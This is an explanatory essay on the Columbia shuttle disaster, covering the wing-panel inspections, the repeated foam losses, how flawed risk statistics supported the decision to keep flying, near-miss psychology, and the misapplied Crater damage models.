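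The investigators took the first possibility seriously. In an April press release, weeks before anyone fired foam at a full RCC panel, they recommended a comprehensive inspection of all RCC parts before the shuttle flew again. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told a Senate committee in May that the board was concerned because NASA did not know the condition of 25-year-old parts, though it was not calling the panels defective. According to SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 3)* (2003), he added that the manufacturer sometimes found serious flaws in returned panels that were invisible to the naked eye. Some NASA experts had objected that better inspections were imperfect and would require removing panels from the wing. Gehman dismissed this as irrelevant, but the difficulty was real. The Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Wing Inspections Urged for Shuttle* quoted Michael Greenfield,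 a senior NASA official, calling RCC a "very difficult material to inspect".

The impact tests that summer strengthened the case that the load, rather than hidden oxidation, explained the failure. The foam broke both RCC panels, which were flightworthy and had histories like that of Columbia's panel. A panel in a condition that inspectors accepted could therefore still fail. The tests don't prove that a panel free of hidden oxidation would have failed too, since both had aged and nobody fired the full-size block at a new one.

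James Walker's stress calculations give a rough idea of how much wear would have been needed to change the result. They put the potential stress in panel 8 at about one and a half times the level at which flown RCC cracked. For a new panel to have survived the same shot, the tested one must have lost about a third of its strength through ageing. Walker's loads were upper limits, so the true fraction could be smaller. The calculations make it likely that the impact was too strong for many sound panels, but they can't show whether a sound panel 8 would have survived.

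The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could not say how much strength Columbia's panel 8 had lost to oxidation, and it listed the effect of ageing on the impact tests as uncertain. By then, engineers had tested only two flown panels to destruction to measure this kind of loss. Those panels had flown 15 and 19 missions, fewer than panel 8 or either panel used in the foam tests.

In the foam tests, the rib of panel 6 broke at a lower stress than engineers had predicted. Nobody had properly measured how RCC behaved under sudden loads, and the board could not tell whether the result reflected ageing, ordinary variation or a poor prediction. It concluded that the computer models needed better criteria for when RCC breaks.

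The untested load therefore better explains why the inspections gave no warning. NASA had reason to improve the inspections regardless of what happened to Columbia, but even with a more accurate estimate of wear, it would still have needed a measurement of strength.

### Damage that might have prompted a wider test

NASA had found an RCC panel damaged by a substantial blow eleven years earlier. When Atlantis returned from STS-45 in April 1992, panel 10 on its right wing had a damaged area of 1.9 by 1.6 inches on the outside and one of 0.5 by 0.1 inches on the inside. The blow had exposed the carbon, which had oxidized, and NASA scrapped the panel.

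The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's volumes differ on what caused the impact. An appendix reports a theory that it was orbital debris or a micrometeorite. The main report, which takes precedence where the volumes disagree, says analysts had concluded that it was a man-made object, which possibly struck during ascent. The difference matters for judging the response, because a strike during ascent would have contradicted the assumption in the requirements that debris would pose no threat during launch.

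Engineers recognized that a similar strike could make a hole large enough for hot gas to enter, burn through the wing spar and destroy the orbiter. They tested the removed panel with a small steel pellet, which damaged both its front and back, and with a soft lead bullet, which left no damage. They then added heat-resistant fabric to the insulation behind the panels. According to their analysis, an orbiter could now survive re-entry with a quarter-inch hole in the underside of panels 8 to 10, or a one-inch hole in the others.

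This was a sensible defence against small, hard objects, but it addressed only whether the wing would survive a hole of a given size, not what kind of object could make a larger one. The lead bullet test may even have given false reassurance about foam, which is much softer, because its tiny projectile could not show the effect of a soft object large enough to load a wide area of the panel.

The next warnings were five places, found by inspectors from 1997 onward, where the silicon carbide coating had come away and left carbon exposed. Three were on parts of Columbia after a single mission in November 1997. The largest of those three pits was only 0.2 inches long, but in two later cases NASA scrapped the panel. One was a panel 8 from Discovery, in January 2000. The other was a panel 10 that technicians repaired in 2001 and that flew once more before they found damage in the repair.

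These losses led NASA to reconsider visual inspection and look for better ways to detect oxidation. That was the right response to a coating problem, and it addressed the property that had not been measured. But when Columbia launched in 2003, routine inspections after each flight were still done by sight and touch.

NASA also had many records of smaller strikes. A sample of 21 post-flight reports listed 43 marks from tiny, very fast objects, the largest 0.2 inches across, and no object had ever gone through an RCC part. When a reporter at a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef asked whether NASA recorded hits to the panels or only damage from any cause, Gehman answered that technicians had counted every nick in the panels, as they did for tiles. But a count of nicks leaves out any blow that made no mark, and it doesn't give the force of those that did. Gehman told the senators that the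 investigation's tests, which had begun that month, were the first to use a piece of foam the size of the one that hit Columbia.

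## Why were 111 safe returns weak evidence about foam?

By January 2003, space shuttles had launched 112 times and returned safely 111 times. Foam played no part in the one loss, that of Challenger. It had come off the External Tank on most flights without ever destroying an orbiter, and shuttle managers took this record as evidence that foam loss did not endanger the crew. Small pieces had hit tiles thousands of times, so the record was good evidence about those strikes, but it was almost no evidence about a large piece hitting a carbon panel, which had never happened as far as anyone knew.

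### A requirement that no flight met

The shuttle's designers considered debris from the tank dangerous and wrote requirements to prevent it. One requirement prohibited any debris from a critical area of the tank before launch and during ascent, except for material that heating normally wears away on the way up. If the tank had met that requirement, requiring almost no impact resistance from the tiles and panels would have been reasonable.

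Columbia's first flight broke the rule in April 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the orbiter to fly if they had known how much debris to expect. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later reviewed pictures from 79 missions and found foam loss on 65, none on eight, and unclear evidence on six. For the other 14, and for 34 missions without pictures, it inferred foam loss from marks on the orbiters' undersides.

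On average, an orbiter came back with 143 marks in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Ice, launch-pad debris and micrometeoroids made some of these, but the board thought foam had made most. The board also found that no mission had met the debris requirements.

In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, who managed NASA's shuttle programme, told the commission investigating Challenger that pieces of foam up to a foot long had hit an orbiter's underside. He cited the episode as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

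### Seven losses from one ramp

The foam that broke Columbia's wing came from the left bipod ramp, one of two foam ramps at the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter. Including that flight, the left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with good enough pictures to tell, or about 10 per cent. The right ramp lost none on the 66 missions with good enough pictures of it, and NASA could not explain the difference.

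| Flight | Foam missing from the left ramp area | Damage found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Tiles that needed repair | Closed the matter after repairing the tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a pit up to 28 inches across | 111 marks on the underside | Made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | A gouge in the tiles, 9 by 4.5 inches | Accepted the risk |
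| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | 290 marks in the tiles | Did not notice the loss until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None linked to the loss | Did not notice the loss until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | A dent in the foam on a booster's attachment ring | Asked for a report and kept flying |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 21–27 by 12–18 inches | A hole in panel 8 of the left wing | Lost Columbia and its crew |

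After STS-7, NASA classified the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The responsible office therefore had to solve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly on the grounds that technicians had repaired the tiles. Their paperwork for the next flight did not mention any fix for the foam loss that had caused the damage.

STS-50 left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, though the gouge was only half an inch deep. Two offices handled it separately. The Integration Office, which dealt with problems involving more than one part of the shuttle, called the damage an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. The office in charge of the tank closed its own anomaly by stating that foam loss was not a safety issue. Both conclusions allowed the shuttle to fly, so nobody had to settle which was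 right.

NASA had pictures of the foam losses on STS-52 and STS-62 but did not notice the losses until the board ordered a review of all launch imagery. Other losses may have gone unrecorded because no camera had a clear view.

Five of the seven known losses happened on Columbia's flights, so board members at first suspected that NASA had overlooked a trend. They then found that Columbia's camera had filmed the tank for longer than the cameras on most other orbiters. Pictures of the ramp existed from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. The cameras explain only part of the difference, since the ramp lost foam on five of Columbia's 26 photographed flights and on two of the other orbiters' 47. With so few losses, chance could account for the rest.

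### How foam loss became routine

NASA had formal labels for problems like this one, but foam did not fit their definitions. An *in-family* problem was one that NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood", though managers could also approve the label for performance outside the permitted limits if it had happened before. An *accepted risk* was a threat that NASA fully understood but could not completely remove, and that arose from circumstances unlikely to recur. *No safety-of-flight issue* meant a threat that NASA understood and that did not endanger the crew or the vehicle.

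Foam loss was familiar, but NASA did not understand it. Engineers thought trapped gas was pushing the foam off and made vent holes to release it, but tests after the accident suggested other mechanisms. Foam loss was also likely to recur, since more than four in five of the missions with pictures showed it. Managers used "accepted risk", which means there is a known threat, almost interchangeably with "no safety-of-flight issue", which means there is none.

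The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA's response to debris strikes weakened. In January 1992, STS-42 came back with 159 marks in its tiles. NASA launched the next mission, STS-45, before closing the anomaly, the first time it had done so for debris. On that flight, something damaged Atlantis's panel 10. After two flights in 1993, managers closed the foam anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family".

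Columbia launched on STS-87 in November 1997 and came back with 109 marks more than an inch across. NASA judged this "out-of-family" and investigated. It traced the extra damage to a new gas used to make some of the foam, which it had adopted to cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Engineers thinned and vented the foam over nine missions until managers judged the loss "acceptable". The board pointed out that this only brought the shedding back to its usual level. By then, managers were judging foam loss against earlier flights, although the requirement still allowed none.

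Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance in her study of the decision to launch Challenger. It can happen without a reckless decision or a broken procedure. The proper boards reviewed most of the foam losses that NASA noticed, and engineers kept trying to improve the foam. But each safe landing made the next departure from the requirement easier to accept, until foam loss seemed like a maintenance problem.

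The board also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped investigate the Challenger disaster. Feynman objected that NASA had treated earlier flights with damaged booster seals as evidence that such damage was safe. The designers had not expected the seals to erode, so the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong". The same objection applies to the foam, which was never supposed to come off.

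### The decision to keep flying

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp hit the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank. It left a dent four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's foam. The piece had a volume of 240 cubic inches, so it would have weighed about a third of a pound, a fifth as much as the block that later broke panel 8 in the tests.

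The group that analysed launch photographs recommended calling the loss an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every other bipod loss it knew of. The board that controlled the shuttle's requirements, chaired by programme manager Ron Dittemore, declined and instead gave the tank office an "action", a task to find the cause and propose a remedy. The report was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

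Managers had to decide whether STS-113 could fly in the meantime. At its Flight Readiness Review on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank programme, presented two slides on the foam loss. They gave these reasons for flying:

- The ramp's design, and the way workers made it, had not changed for many flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was false.
- No orbiter had suffered dangerous damage from foam, including on three known flights with bipod losses.
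- Experienced workers had shaped the ramps, using approved methods and the usual inspections.
- The probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights".

Smelser concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". The board called the rationale seriously flawed. Skilled workers had also made the ramps that shed foam, so their experience was no reason to expect the next ramp to keep its foam. An unchanged probability of foam loss was reassuring only if it was already low enough, and the slides included no analysis showing that it was.

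NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight, based on the 61 flights since the last bipod loss it knew of. The office assumed that the two ramps were equally likely to shed foam. One loss among 122 ramps is 0.8 per cent, which is presumably where the 99 per cent came from.

The calculation left out the foam losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50, and it counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. If the office had divided the four losses NASA knew of by the 71 flights with good pictures, it would have got nearly 6 per cent. Adding the two losses that NASA had missed raises this to 8.5 per cent. At that rate, the left ramp had about a one in six chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights.

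The head of safety questioned the reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". They thereby acknowledged a threat, but they did not change the tank or delay the launch. STS-113 flew at night, so nobody knows whether its ramp lost foam. Linda Ham, a manager who had attended the review, called its rationale "lousy" in an e-mail while Columbia was in orbit.

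### How much risk can a clean record rule out?

Both the slides and the managers relied on a run of flights without a disaster. Such a run does limit how high the risk can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a flight ends in the loss of the orbiter. Suppose that p is the same on every flight and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of n flights without a loss is then

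(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the risk, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

There is a shortcut for large n. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

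p ≈ 3/n

For 111 safe re-entries, the statistical rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2.7 per cent on the risk of losing a shuttle on re-entry, or one loss in every 37 flights. The record also could not exclude a much lower risk that would still have been unacceptable for a vehicle with a crew. If each flight had carried a 1 per cent risk, there would have been a 33 per cent chance of 111 safe returns in a row.

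But foam from the bipod ramp could destroy an orbiter only on flights when it came off. There were six known cases of this before Columbia's last flight, and with six trials the exact formula gives a bound of 39 per cent per event. The shortcut gives 50 per cent because it is inaccurate for small numbers. The table shows how much the answer depends on what we count as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Number without disaster | 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster in each |
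|---|---|---|
| A mark in the tiles, from any debris | About 16,000 | 0.02% |
| A return from space | 111 | 2.7% |
| A known loss of bipod foam | 6 | 39% |
| A bipod loss NASA knew of in October 2002 | 4 | 53% |
| A bipod loss about as large as Columbia's | 2 | 78% |
| A large piece of foam known to have hit an RCC panel | 0 | 100% |

These bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A bound of 39 per cent means that six harmless events are too few to rule out a risk that high, but they are also consistent with no risk at all. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to estimate risk from a clean record. It starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.9 per cent for 111 returns and 12.5 per cent for six bipod losses.

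The formula's assumptions fit the shuttle flights poorly. The chance of disaster varied from flight to flight because the missing pieces of foam ranged from three square inches to well over 200. The STS-112 piece came off below the speed of sound, while Columbia's came off at more than twice that speed. Most pieces missed the leading edge. The tank's design also changed over the years, and the panels aged.

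Unseen foam losses also affect the count, but in the managers' favour. If the ramp lost foam as often on flights without good pictures as on the others, there were probably nine or ten losses before Columbia's last flight. All of them were harmless, which would lower the bound to between 26 and 28 per cent, so the risk could still have been very large.

A better formula would not have solved the problem, because most of the returns NASA could count as trials did not involve the dangerous event. Counting only similar events would have left two trials or none. With no trials, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p, so the record would put no limit on the risk.

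The same problem arises with a long-used safety filter. A million ordinary requests without a failure would suggest that the filter fails on at most about three in a million such requests, but wouldn't show how often it fails on requests in code. A developer can also count only the failures it notices, just as NASA could count only the missing foam it noticed in its pictures.

### A near miss as success and as warning

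The foam losses told NASA two things about risk. Write the risk from bipod foam on each flight as

chance that foam comes off × chance that the loose foam destroys the orbiter

The designers had meant the chance of losing foam to be zero, and each loss showed that it was not. Each safe landing after a loss was also some evidence that the chance of a loss being fatal was not close to one. A near miss therefore raises the first estimate and lowers the second. The same flight can look like a success to someone who notices only the safe landing and like a warning to someone who notices only the missing foam.

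It is reasonable to take some comfort from a safe landing. Suppose an engineer had thought it equally likely that bipod foam losses were harmless or that each had a one in four chance of destroying the orbiter. Six safe landings after such losses would be certain in the first case and have an 18 per cent chance in the second, so the engineer should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50 to about 15 per cent. A 15 per cent chance of such a serious danger would still justify testing a panel.

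Experiments suggest that people often take more comfort from near misses than the evidence warrants. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, but significantly different for the failure.

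Dillon and Tinsley then studied how near misses affected people's own choices. In one experiment, they gave all participants data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Information about near misses led people to choose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so the result is hard to explain as careful updating on evidence. The researchers speculated that the feeling of risk comes from mental associations, while people work out probabilities by applying rules.

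People's response to a near miss can depend on whether it caused visible damage. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) asked people how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read about none. A near miss with obvious harm did not have this effect. The harmless near miss did not change people's general willingness to take risks, but it made them more optimistic, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions.

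Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey found a similar pattern among pilots, as Dolan reported in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (2019). They had 142 pilots read about flights that took off in doubtful weather. The flights began identically but ended in an uneventful landing, a narrow escape from cloud or a crash. Participants judged the decisions behind the narrow escape much like those behind the uneventful flight, but thought the pilot who crashed was a worse decision-maker and had taken more risk. Walmsley cautioned that the participants mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

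These studies used written scenarios or simulated tasks, and evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon described a study of two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina. The researchers found no sign that this had made people less willing to evacuate before the second. Airlines do learn from close calls but could do better, according to *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), a Claims Journal article about a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Complacency after a near miss is therefore common, but organizations can resist it.

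The shuttle's history is similarly mixed. In December 1988, debris hit Atlantis on STS-27R, leaving 707 marks, 298 of them more than an inch across, and knocking off a whole tile. The commander, Robert Gibson, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that hot air might have burned through the orbiter's skin if the missing tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. Investigators traced the debris to insulation on a booster's nose, and NASA switched to an improved material. But the large gouge from STS-50 was visible too, and NASA only accepted the risk. NASA seems to have responded best when it could blame a particular material and replace it.

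### What the managers had to go on

The managers had better reasons for confidence than those on the slides. Orbiters had survived about 16,000 marks in their tiles, most of them probably from foam. At least two pieces about as large as the one that hit Columbia had come off the same ramp on earlier flights, and the orbiters had landed safely. This record justified treating damage from the usual kind of foam strike mainly as a repair job.

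In a formal risk study in 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000. They combined the chances that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through the skin, and that this would disable something vital. Debris accounted for about 40 per cent of the risk, or roughly one mission in 2,500. The estimate rested on limited data and simplifying assumptions, but the board thought the approach was useful and that NASA had underused it. However, the study covered the tiles and not the carbon panels.

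Hindsight also makes it easy to overestimate how obvious the danger was. Dolan reports a second experiment, in which Walmsley and Gilbey asked 62 pilots to predict how three planned flights would turn out. Ten days later they told the pilots the results and asked them to recall their predictions. For flights that had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Anyone who reads the foam record after the accident is prone to the same mistake. Even so, the false statements about the ramp's design and the errors in the 99 per cent estimate could have been found in October 2002, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that several managers came to see accepting the rationale as a serious error.

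The schedule gave managers a reason not to examine the foam problem too closely. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing support in the White House and Congress if it missed that date. To meet it, NASA had to launch ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the programme had used up all its spare time and expected to be a month or two late.

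STS-113 was under more immediate pressure because it was to bring home a crew from the station. A delay to study foam would have disrupted the schedule and, if it pushed the mission past early December, kept those astronauts in orbit beyond the agreed limit of 180 days.

Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure, but many people working for them disagreed, and the board believed the workforce. The board was more cautious about whether this pressure affected decisions about foam, concluding that the launch date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the STS-112 strike. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. No document shows anyone choosing the schedule over a foam investigation, but managers departed from their usual practice when following it could have delayed a launch.

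That departure also affected Columbia's final flight, STS-107. Programme rules required the flight's readiness review to discuss unresolved anomalies but not unresolved actions, and the review's documents contain no discussion of the foam lost on STS-112. The tank office had not delivered its report on the cause when Columbia launched.

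## Why did the damage analysis during the flight miss the breach?

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made two calculations of the damage the foam might have done, one for the tiles and one for a carbon panel. The calculated damage was deeper than the thickness of many of the tiles and of the panel. The engineers found reasons to discount both results and told managers that the orbiter could return safely. Later tests suggest that they were roughly right about the tiles, but they were wrong about the panel. They could not tell the two cases apart from the evidence they had.

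### Where did the foam hit?

Photo analysts found the strike on the morning of 17 January, but no camera had a clear view of it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, two of the five tracking camera sites could not see the strike, a third lost track of Columbia, a fourth was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the fifth showed only the top of the wing. No fragments appeared above the wing, so the analysts concluded that the foam had struck below the leading edge, which drew attention to the tiles.

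NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. Boeing engineers worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the foam was travelling at about 750 feet per second and struck at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The board later called their early estimates "remarkably accurate".

The place of impact was much harder to work out. In *STS-107 Debris Impacting Orbiter Wing*, a set of Boeing slides dated 21 January, Ortiz, Green and colleagues (2003) calculated the debris's possible paths from the tank to the wing. They expected impact angles below 10 degrees around the landing-gear well and up to 22 degrees on the RCC panels, where the wing curves. They warned that their calculations were too uncertain to predict the impact area well. Across all the team's trajectory work, twelve scenarios ended on tiles and one on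 RCC, at 21 degrees. A panel therefore looked like an unlikely target, although nobody had shown that the scenarios were equally probable.

### The Crater equation

Boeing estimated damage to the tiles with a program called Crater. Engineers on the Apollo programme developed its equation in 1966 to predict the pits that micrometeoroids would make, and others adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA normally used Crater on launch day to judge whether ice falling from the tank would be dangerous, and nobody had used it during a flight before.

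The equation gives the depth p, in inches, to which a projectile digs into a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

The right-hand column below shows the values from one case in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), Boeing's slides of 23 January.

| Symbol | Meaning | Boeing's value |
|---|---|---|
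| L | Length of the foam | 20 inches |
| d | Diameter of the foam | 6 inches |
| ρ₁ | Density of the foam | 0.0014 pounds per cubic inch |
| V | Speed perpendicular to the tile | 1,500 inches per second |
| V* | Perpendicular speed needed to break the tile's coating | 400 inches per second |
| S | Crushing strength of the tile | 53 pounds per square inch |
| ρ₂ | Density of the tile | 0.0052 pounds per cubic inch |

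Below the speed V*, the coating holds and there is no crater. Above it, doubling the excess speed makes the crater about 59 per cent deeper. For projectiles of the same shape, the depth is proportional to their size. A stronger or denser tile reduces the depth. The number 0.0195 fits the equation to test results and has no physical meaning of its own.

Boeing's case had the foam travelling at 720 feet per second and striking at 10 degrees. The perpendicular speed is 720 × 12 × sin 10°, or 1,500 inches per second, which is 1,100 above the threshold. The equation then gives

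p = 0.0195 × 1.72 × 6 × 0.1696 × 106.6 ÷ (2.70 × 0.416) ≈ 3.24 inches

The figure on the slide is 3.37 inches. The 4 per cent difference disappears if the exponents 2/3 and 1/6 are rounded to 0.67 and 0.17, as Boeing's spreadsheet probably did. Both figures exceed the thickness of every tile at the six places Boeing examined, where the tiles were 1.7 to 3.1 inches thick. Parker and colleagues also ran Crater with the estimated conditions at each of those places. In six of the nine combinations of place and tile type, the calculated depth exceeded the tile's full thickness.

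The engineers had good reason to doubt these numbers, because the foam was far larger than anything in the tests used to develop the equation. The table uses the limits that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published.

| Input | Validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
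| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's density, speed and proportions were all within the limits, but its volume was about 400 times the largest tested. Boeing's slides used a larger estimate of the volume, 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the largest tested. The tests had also used single tiles rather than a tiled surface. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit an orbiter.

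The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this foam. Boeing was moving responsibility for the program from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston that month. The Houston engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

### Why the engineers discounted the tile result

The engineers argued that the Crater equation overestimated damage. In earlier tests, it had predicted deeper craters than the projectiles made, and had even predicted damage where there was none. They also argued that it left out the densified layer at the base of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above it. They concluded that this layer would stop the foam, leaving some insulation over the aluminium. The board found that the engineers had no theoretical or experimental support for assuming the layer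 would stop such a large piece.

Boeing's own slides contained a reason to distrust the first argument. Crater had overestimated damage mainly because the tile's hard coating stopped small pieces of foam better than the equation predicted. But larger pieces had broken the coating more easily, and Parker and colleagues extended that trend to pieces the size of the ramp.

| Volume of foam | Perpendicular speed needed to break the coating | Basis |
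|---|---|---|
| 0.11 cubic inches | 542 feet per second | Test |
| 0.33 cubic inches | 375 feet per second | Test |
| 1 cubic inch | 267 feet per second | Test |
| 3 cubic inches | 208 feet per second | Test |
| 1,920 cubic inches | 33 feet per second | Extrapolation |

In the tests, the threshold fell roughly in proportion to the volume raised to the power −0.29. Extrapolating that curve gives a figure close to Boeing's 33 feet per second. If the extrapolation was right, the coating would offer almost no protection against a large piece, and the main reason for expecting Crater to overestimate the damage would disappear.

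The only full-size comparison was the foam strike on STS-50 in 1992, which left a gouge half an inch deep. Crater calculated a similar depth, 0.53 inches, for an estimated impact angle of 3.2 degrees. Adding two degrees to the angle tripled the calculated depth to 1.6 inches. The slides warned that a small increase in energy could greatly increase the damage, and that Columbia's foam had probably struck at a steeper angle.

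James Walker's later modelling for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggests that the extrapolation was wrong. Walker's threshold for crushing a tile, a perpendicular speed of about 224 feet per second, does not depend on the size of the piece, as long as the piece is wide enough to load the tile fully. Very small pieces probably buckled first, which would explain why they needed higher speeds. The threshold would then stop falling at about the size where the tests ended, instead of dropping to 33 feet per second. The perpendicular speed in Boeing's case was 125 feet per second, so the Crater equation gives no damage if Walker's threshold replaces Boeing's.

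The full-size shots at tiles after the accident agreed with Walker, so the engineers had been right to expect less tile damage than Crater predicted. But they reached that conclusion before anyone had done the tests that support it.

### The estimate for the carbon panels

Crater applied only to tiles. For the wing's leading edge, Boeing used a similar equation that engineers had checked in 1984 by firing ice at RCC. They wanted to know how thick a panel should be to resist ice, which they then considered the only realistic threat. The ice cylinders they fired were 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long.

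Parker and colleagues applied the equation to a block of foam measuring 20 by 10 by 6 inches and travelling at 720 feet per second. A typical panel was 0.233 inches thick.

| Angle of impact | Predicted depth of damage | Share of panel thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.11 inches | 47% |
| 10° | 0.18 inches | 77% |
| 15° | 0.23 inches | 99% |
| 20° | 0.28 inches | 120% |
| 25° | 0.33 inches | 142% |

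At 21 degrees, the angle in the only scenario where the foam hit reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), the calculation predicted a penetration depth of about 0.29 inches, enough to go through the panel. The slide nevertheless described RCC as "clearly capable" of withstanding impacts at angles up to at least 15 degrees, although the predicted depth at that angle was only 0.003 inches less than the panel's thickness. It added that 21 degrees would not be a problem either, because foam was softer than ice. The summary predicted damage only to the panel's coating.

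The engineers acknowledged in the same slides that they had no test of foam on RCC to support this. The coating was at most 0.04 inches thick, so they were assuming the true damage would be no more than about a seventh of the calculated depth. Some members of the team were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the damage to the RCC again.

Foam the same size as the ice would almost certainly have done less harm, because foam crushes and spreads the force out, while a small piece of ice concentrates its force and can punch into a surface. But each ice cylinder had a volume of about 2.3 cubic inches and would have weighed a little over an ounce. Columbia's foam weighed roughly 22 times as much, and its area of contact could be hundreds of times larger. Impact tests later showed that a large soft block could bend a panel until it broke without exerting much pressure at any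 one point.

The engineers may also have counted foam's low density twice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that they relied on foam being less dense than ice, but the slide already listed foam's density, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, among the conditions of the calculation. If the equation used that figure, as Crater does, the predicted depths already accounted for the low density, and foam's softness was the only remaining reason to reduce them.

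The ice equation's warning turned out to be correct, but the equation was not a good model of the accident. It calculated how far an object would dig into RCC, whereas the foam in the tests broke a panel by bending it. In the first test on RCC, foam at a similar speed only cracked a panel. The equation's result was a reason to look at the wing, but it was too uncertain to establish whether there was a hole.

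### When is a model conservative?

Engineers call a damage model conservative if it errs on the side of safety by predicting more damage than occurs. Crater was conservative in tests, but that finding applies only to conditions like those tested.

In tests with pieces up to 3 cubic inches, the Crater model usually predicted more damage than actually occurred. The tests did not show whether this held at 1,200 cubic inches, where the model could have predicted ten times the actual damage or half of it. A model can switch from overestimating to underestimating when the size of the object changes which physical effect matters most. The board judged that Crater's predictions were conservative inside its validated limits and of unknown precision outside them.

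Because the team called Crater "conservative", meaning that it tended to overestimate damage, its results were unlikely to alarm them. They attributed its prediction of deep damage to this tendency, and would have accepted a prediction of shallow damage as reassuring. People could easily make the same mistake with a safety filter that blocks too many harmless texts on its benchmark, since this does not mean that it will also err toward blocking a kind of text the benchmark lacks.

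Other computer codes could handle larger objects and more materials, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this work because checking them against tests would take time. The engineers could not have removed the uncertainty that week with the calculations available to them, but they knew that a picture of the wing could reduce it.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

On 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office for the flight. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had struck and that it was using Crater far outside the range of its test data, but concluded that its analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

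Parker and colleagues judged whether the shuttle could return safely using criteria from a 1996 study of orbital debris damage, which were looser than the shuttle's ordinary design rules. The criteria allowed the structure to heat well above its 350°F design limit, and even allowed small holes in less critical areas, if the orbiter could still land. The engineers had calculated the effects of losing a single tile at several places, but had not finished two cases with wider tile damage. For the RCC, they considered a panel 9 that had lost its coating and predicted that re-entry would remove 0.09 of the 0.193 inches of carbon. The slides contained no heating calculation for a panel with a hole in it.

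An hour later, McCormack summarized the findings for the Mission Management Team, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam, where it had hit and at what angle. He spent one sentence on the carbon panels, saying that nobody saw an issue if the foam had hit them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, asked whether this meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

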